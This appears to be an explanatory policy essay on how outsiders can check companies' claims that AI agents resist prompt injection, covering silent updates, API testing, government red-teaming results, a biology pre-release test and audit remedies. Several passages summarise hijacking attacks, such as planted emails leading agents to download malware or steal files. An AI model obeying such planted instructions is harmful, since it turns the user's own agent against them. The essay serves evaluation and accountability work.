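Suppose that in March a researcher reports a prompt injection planted in an email, and in April she finds that it no longer works. The company may have retrained the model, taught a filter to recognise the email, removed a tool or changed the system prompt. She can try rewording the email. If every rewording fails too, the cause is probably not a filter that matches exact phrases, but she cannot tell a good classifier from a retrained model, because both would stop the reworded versions. She also cannot see whether her email went into the training data. If it did, its failure in April is weak evidence that other attacks would fail.

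She may also not know that anything has changed. Companies can replace the model behind a product without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. An outsider can look for silent updates by running the same attacks at intervals, but this gets harder as models improve. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she needs about

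$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs before the change and as many after it. If the rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent, 55 runs each time are enough. If it falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, she needs about 900. She also has to have done the first set before the update, since afterwards the old version may be gone.

Two users may also get different behaviour from the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more for users it flags as potentially high risk. The feature is meant for dangerous requests, not for instructions planted in emails, but a researcher who sends hundreds of attacks is a likely candidate for flagging. She could then be testing a more cautious agent than the one other users get.

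### What the programming interface adds

Developers can also pay to use a model through its programming interface (API). They choose the model by name, write their own system prompt, connect their own tools and run thousands of tests automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed until the company retires them, so a researcher can run the same attacks on an old model and a new one. She can then estimate $a$ and $c$, provided the company isn't also filtering what passes through the API.

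API access is enough to challenge a company's own figures. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, as TechRepublic reported, indirect attacks succeeded 3.32 per cent of the time against the Terra model and 2.94 per cent against Luna, so Luna looked marginally safer. Yet with ten attempts per case, Yin and colleagues' trained attacker broke Luna 93.8 per cent of the time, about twice as often as Terra. The two tests used different tasks and counted attempts differently. But ten independent attempts at OpenAI's rate for Luna would succeed only

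$$1-(1-0.0294)^{10} \approx 26 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. A customer choosing between the two models from OpenAI's averages would have had no hint that a trained attacker could find one of them so much easier to hijack.

The API result doesn't show how ChatGPT would perform, because Yin and colleagues built their own agent around the model, without the confirmation requests or link checks that OpenAI puts around its own. Outsiders can therefore use API access to test claims about a model, but claims about what happens to users are better tested on the public product.

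Researchers also have to trust the version name of a closed model, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because nobody outside the company has a reference copy. They can only compare the model with its own earlier behaviour. Anyone can check an open model by running the published parameters and comparing the outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 services that rent out access to Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's own version.

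Companies' own reports can also be vague about which version of a model produced a score. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

### Rules against testing, and proposals to protect researchers

Testing a product's defenses may break its terms of use. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to bypass its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden people to use prompt injection to get harmful outputs without its permission. Companies have good reason for such rules, because an attacker practising on a private account looks much like a researcher. But if a company enforces the rules strictly, it can decide who may check its claims.

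For most prompt injection research, the main risk to researchers is losing their accounts rather than going to prison. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or suspending their accounts, and it doesn't apply in other countries. In Britain, campaigners have asked Parliament to add a defence for such research to the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

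*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies voluntarily make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect researchers who do such work from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them, or by giving them an independent appeal.

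The obvious objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. This is a bigger problem for the second promise than the first. A court or company can judge after the fact whether someone attacked only their own accounts, reported what they found and stole nothing. An automated system that suspends accounts must act immediately, with much less information, so the proposal has outside bodies vouch for people.

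A safe harbour for research on indirect injection also needs a limit that matters less for jailbreaks. It could reasonably cover a researcher who plants text in her own mailbox, which puts only her at risk, but exclude one who posts it on a public page, where strangers' agents may read it and act on it.

Rules for reporting software flaws also need adapting, because a conventional bug either exists or doesn't, while a planted text may work in three conversations out of ten and stop working after an update. The British government's AI Security Institute has explored with the National Cyber Security Centre how far the usual practice for disclosing software flaws can apply to AI safeguards.

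### Early access and versions without safeguards

Companies give some testers access before release, while the company can still change the model, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, dealt with this risk when it tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built and then attacked the released product.

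Invited testers may also get model versions with some safeguards switched off, which is the only reliable way for an outsider to measure $c$. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both agencies models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then refine it to get past each added defence. They also received descriptions of the safeguards, lists of known vulnerabilities and Anthropic's classifier scores for their attempts.

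OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access in 2025, but for tests of biological misuse, not prompt injection. The access included prototypes of safeguards and the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts.

A recent biology assessment shows what such access can reveal. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the model's release. The versions shared one checkpoint, a saved state of the model's parameters, but had different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model should refuse to help someone evade companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders.

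| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Production safeguards on | 100% |
| Biological classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, corrected version | 100% |

Comparable versions of earlier models had refused every request even without the classifiers. Someone testing only the production versions would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the model's own resistance had nearly disappeared. Some failures were less serious than others because the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

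SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or a company might turn the classifiers off for trusted customers. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection. In the browser test, Anthropic's safeguards hid a similar weakness in Mythos 5, and the public knows this only because Anthropic chose to also publish the results without the safeguards.

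OpenAI's corrected version passed the test that the first one had failed. This shows that OpenAI fixed the reported behaviour, but not how far the fix extends to other requests. SecureBio doesn't say what OpenAI changed. Since the versions shared a checkpoint, OpenAI may have added an instruction or another layer rather than retrained the model. So even a tester with this much access could see that the behaviour had changed but couldn't attribute the change to training.

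### Training records and logs

Outsiders can answer some questions only with the company's own records. Training records would show which attacks the model was trained on and whether any of them, or close copies, were also in the test. Deployment logs would show which version served which users on which dates. Incident logs would show how often the company detected a hijacking, though not how many it missed.

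Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists training records among what it gave the two governments' testers. An auditor who had those records could search the training data for the test attacks and for lightly reworded copies of them. Finding shared strategies would be harder, because two attacks can use the same trick without sharing a sentence. An auditor could use a language model to sort the attacks by strategy, as He and colleagues did.

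A company's records are also limited as proof because the company writes them and decides what to hand over. Even a complete list of training attacks doesn't show what the training achieved. Measuring that would require comparing the model with a twin trained without the attacks. Building a twin of a flagship model is expensive, but it might be affordable if the company removes the attacks only from the last stage of training.

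### What governments have tested and published

CAISI and UK AISI have much better access than the public, but have published little on prompt injection. The most detailed account is CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025. It describes tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on one set of office tasks and testing them on another. The best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings (travel, banking and workplace chat).

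CAISI also separated the results by the attacker's goal. Attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average across five goals, and 80 per cent when CAISI allowed 25 attempts at each. The goals included sending a harmless email to a stranger, downloading a malicious program, which worked often, and stealing and deleting the user's files, which worked less often but would do far more damage. Two models with the same average could therefore pose very different risks.

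In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models it tested. That ratio doesn't show whether the American models were safe, since rates of 12 and 1 per cent would give the same ratio as 60 and 5 per cent. CAISI was also evaluating Chinese models as part of a government plan, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates". The finding may well be right, but buyers would learn more if an agency ranked American products against each other.

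The ChatGPT Agent test is the clearest case of a government breaking a finished product. CAISI found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. That is fast for retraining and testing a model, so the fix was probably to the software, and the case shows little about adversarial training.

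Anthropic reported that government testers used prompt injection to get past early versions of its classifiers, and that the company then patched the weakness. Those classifiers guard against jailbreaks, so this result isn't about agents that read email from strangers.

CAISI also says it will use data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to improve its measurements. In January 2026, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked the public for evidence on securing AI agents, including against hijacking. The responses may inform technical guidelines.

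As of late October 2026, no title in UK AISI's blog index mentions prompt injection. Its recent work focuses on what attackers can do with models and whether models stay under control. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results don't describe the public products. CAISI likewise disabled system-level safeguards on American models when it compared their hacking ability with that of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Both agencies can evidently get the kind of access needed to test adversarial training, but in their published work they have used it to study other questions.

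This partly reflects the agencies' aims. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two: helping governments understand the risks and helping developers fix their systems. Neither aim requires the agency to tell customers which agent is safer, and a company might share less with a tester that published every bad result.

The access is also voluntary. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days with an advanced model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). In August the UK's AI minister defended his country's voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

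### Laws that require proof of a security claim

Consumer-protection law comes closest to covering companies' announcements about hardened models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bans deceptive claims and requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that says tests prove something must have those tests. In 2025, for example, the FTC applied this requirement to AI by ordering Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. EU law similarly lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

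These rules cover only some of what companies say about prompt injection. OpenAI's statement that it had rolled out the hardened model to all Atlas users is a factual claim that records could prove or refute. Google's statement that training "significantly enhanced" Gemini's resistance is vaguer but still testable. OpenAI's optimism about reducing the risk over time is an opinion. A company that also says the problem may never be solved is less likely to mislead readers, which lowers its legal risk.

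The weakness of these rules is that they require a company to have the evidence but not to publish it. The regulator has to ask for it, and individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute. State laws allow private suits, but California courts have held that a private plaintiff must prove a claim false and can't simply demand the evidence behind it. An outsider who can measure only $d$ would struggle to prove that a claim about training is false.

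The EU AI Act is more specific, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. An agent that screens job applications counts as high-risk, and an instruction planted in a CV is plainly an attack of this kind. The Act also requires providers to tell business customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested and what the customers can expect. This is the closest these laws come to requiring companies to disclose an attack success rate. But an agent that summarises its owner's mail generally isn't high-risk, and most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

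Separate duties apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing for "systemic" risks. The documentation goes to regulators, not to the public. The EU's code of practice for such models lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The theft of one user's email isn't on the list, but a weakness that let one attacker hijack millions of agents might count as a large-scale cyberattack risk.

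California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Hijacked agents could conceivably do that much harm together, but an ordinary prompt injection would do far less. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its own framework. This gives companies an incentive to leave prompt injection out of their frameworks, because any promises they made about it there would become enforceable.

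New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It works in much the same way and requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the Illinois law resembles the other two, its auditors will probably focus on catastrophic risk and examine prompt injection only where a company's framework mentions it.

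The White House accord of September 2026 sets the earliest deadline for hiring outside auditors but is the least binding. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). Microsoft, the maker of Copilot, isn't among them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

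The accord also doesn't say who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could accept a narrow scope or review controls it helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she gains if the rules favour accredited firms like hers, but her criticism is sound. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still set the scope of their own oversight. An auditor will therefore examine resistance to prompt injection only if the company includes it.

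| Rule | Does it reach prompt injection? | Who sees the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | Yes, when a company makes a factual claim about it | A regulator or court that asks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Regulators and business customers |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Only as part of a systemic risk | Regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it could contribute to a catastrophe | The public, in summary |
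| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | The public sees the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably much as in California | Auditors, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Only if the company includes it | The auditor and a board committee |

None of these rules requires a company to publish before-and-after success rates for a consumer agent that it describes as hardened.

### Remedies that would make the claims checkable

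The easiest remedy is a version identifier that users can see in the product. It should change whenever the company changes the model, the system prompt, the filters or the agent's permissions, because any of these can change the attack success rate. Researchers could then say exactly which version they had attacked, and customers could tell whether a published figure still applied to the product they were using. The identifier would not show how well that version resists attack.

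A company could make the identifier harder to falsify by publishing a cryptographic hash,

$$h = \text{Hash}(\text{parameters},\, \text{prompt},\, \text{filters},\, \text{permissions}).$$

The hash $h$ is a short string that reveals nothing useful about its inputs but changes completely if any of them changes. An auditor with access to the system could recompute $h$ later and confirm that the company had kept the version it described. A match wouldn't prove that the company had served that version to every user, so the auditor would still need the deployment logs.

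The next remedy deals with attacks that leak into training. An outside body would keep a private collection of attacks, run it on each new model and publish the success rate but not the attacks themselves. Gray Swan already does something similar by withholding part of its contest data from the companies. It also sells them red-teaming, the kind of commercial tie that Desai wants assessors to disclose.

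Such attacks are hard to keep secret because a closed model runs on its developer's servers. Once the outside body uses an attack, the developer has a copy and could train on it, even unintentionally if the text is collected with other traffic. The body could require the developer to delete the test traffic, though only an audit could confirm the deletion. It could instead retire each attack after using it, but it would then need a steady supply of new ones from contests or its own red team. If it held 3,000 attacks and used 500 per test, for example, they would last for six tests.

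Repeated tests address silent updates. Desai mentions AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests every quarter. That is a big improvement on a single test at release, but a company can replace a model twice between quarterly tests. A better rule would require a short test after every significant change and a full one each quarter. The short test could catch a large loss of resistance, such as a tenfold rise in the failure rate. It would miss small losses because detecting small changes takes many runs. An outsider needs 900 to notice a fall in the failure rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

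Audited before-and-after results are the most informative remedy and the most demanding. An independent tester would receive the old and new models, each with and without safeguards, and measure all four success rates using attacks the company hadn't chosen. The published report would give the attempt budget and other details needed to interpret a success rate, along with how many ordinary tasks each version completed. It should also separate results by type of harm, as CAISI did, and by number of attempts. Companies don't always report these breakdowns. VentureBeat noted in March 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores for prompt injection without separating them by type of agent or showing how they changed over repeated attempts.

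| Claim to check | Version identifier | Private attacks held by an outside body | Tests after updates | Audited before-and-after test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardened model is in the product | Partly | No | No | Yes, with deployment logs |
| The model resists new attacks better | No | Yes, if both models are available | Partly | Yes |
| The resistance has lasted | Partly | No | Yes | Only on the test date |
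| Adversarial training caused the gain | No | No | No | Only with a twin model |

SecureBio's work suggests that such an audit needn't delay a release for long. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access, within the 30 days that the US executive order encourages. An injection audit might take longer, because skilled attackers need time to adapt to each version, but it could begin before release and continue afterwards.

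The audit is possible only if the old model still exists. Companies retire models to free up computing power, and once a product has closed, as Atlas has, auditors can make the comparison only if someone kept its parameters and filters. Requiring companies to preserve each deployed version for a year or two would cost little beyond storage, and it would let auditors test claims that nobody questioned at the time.
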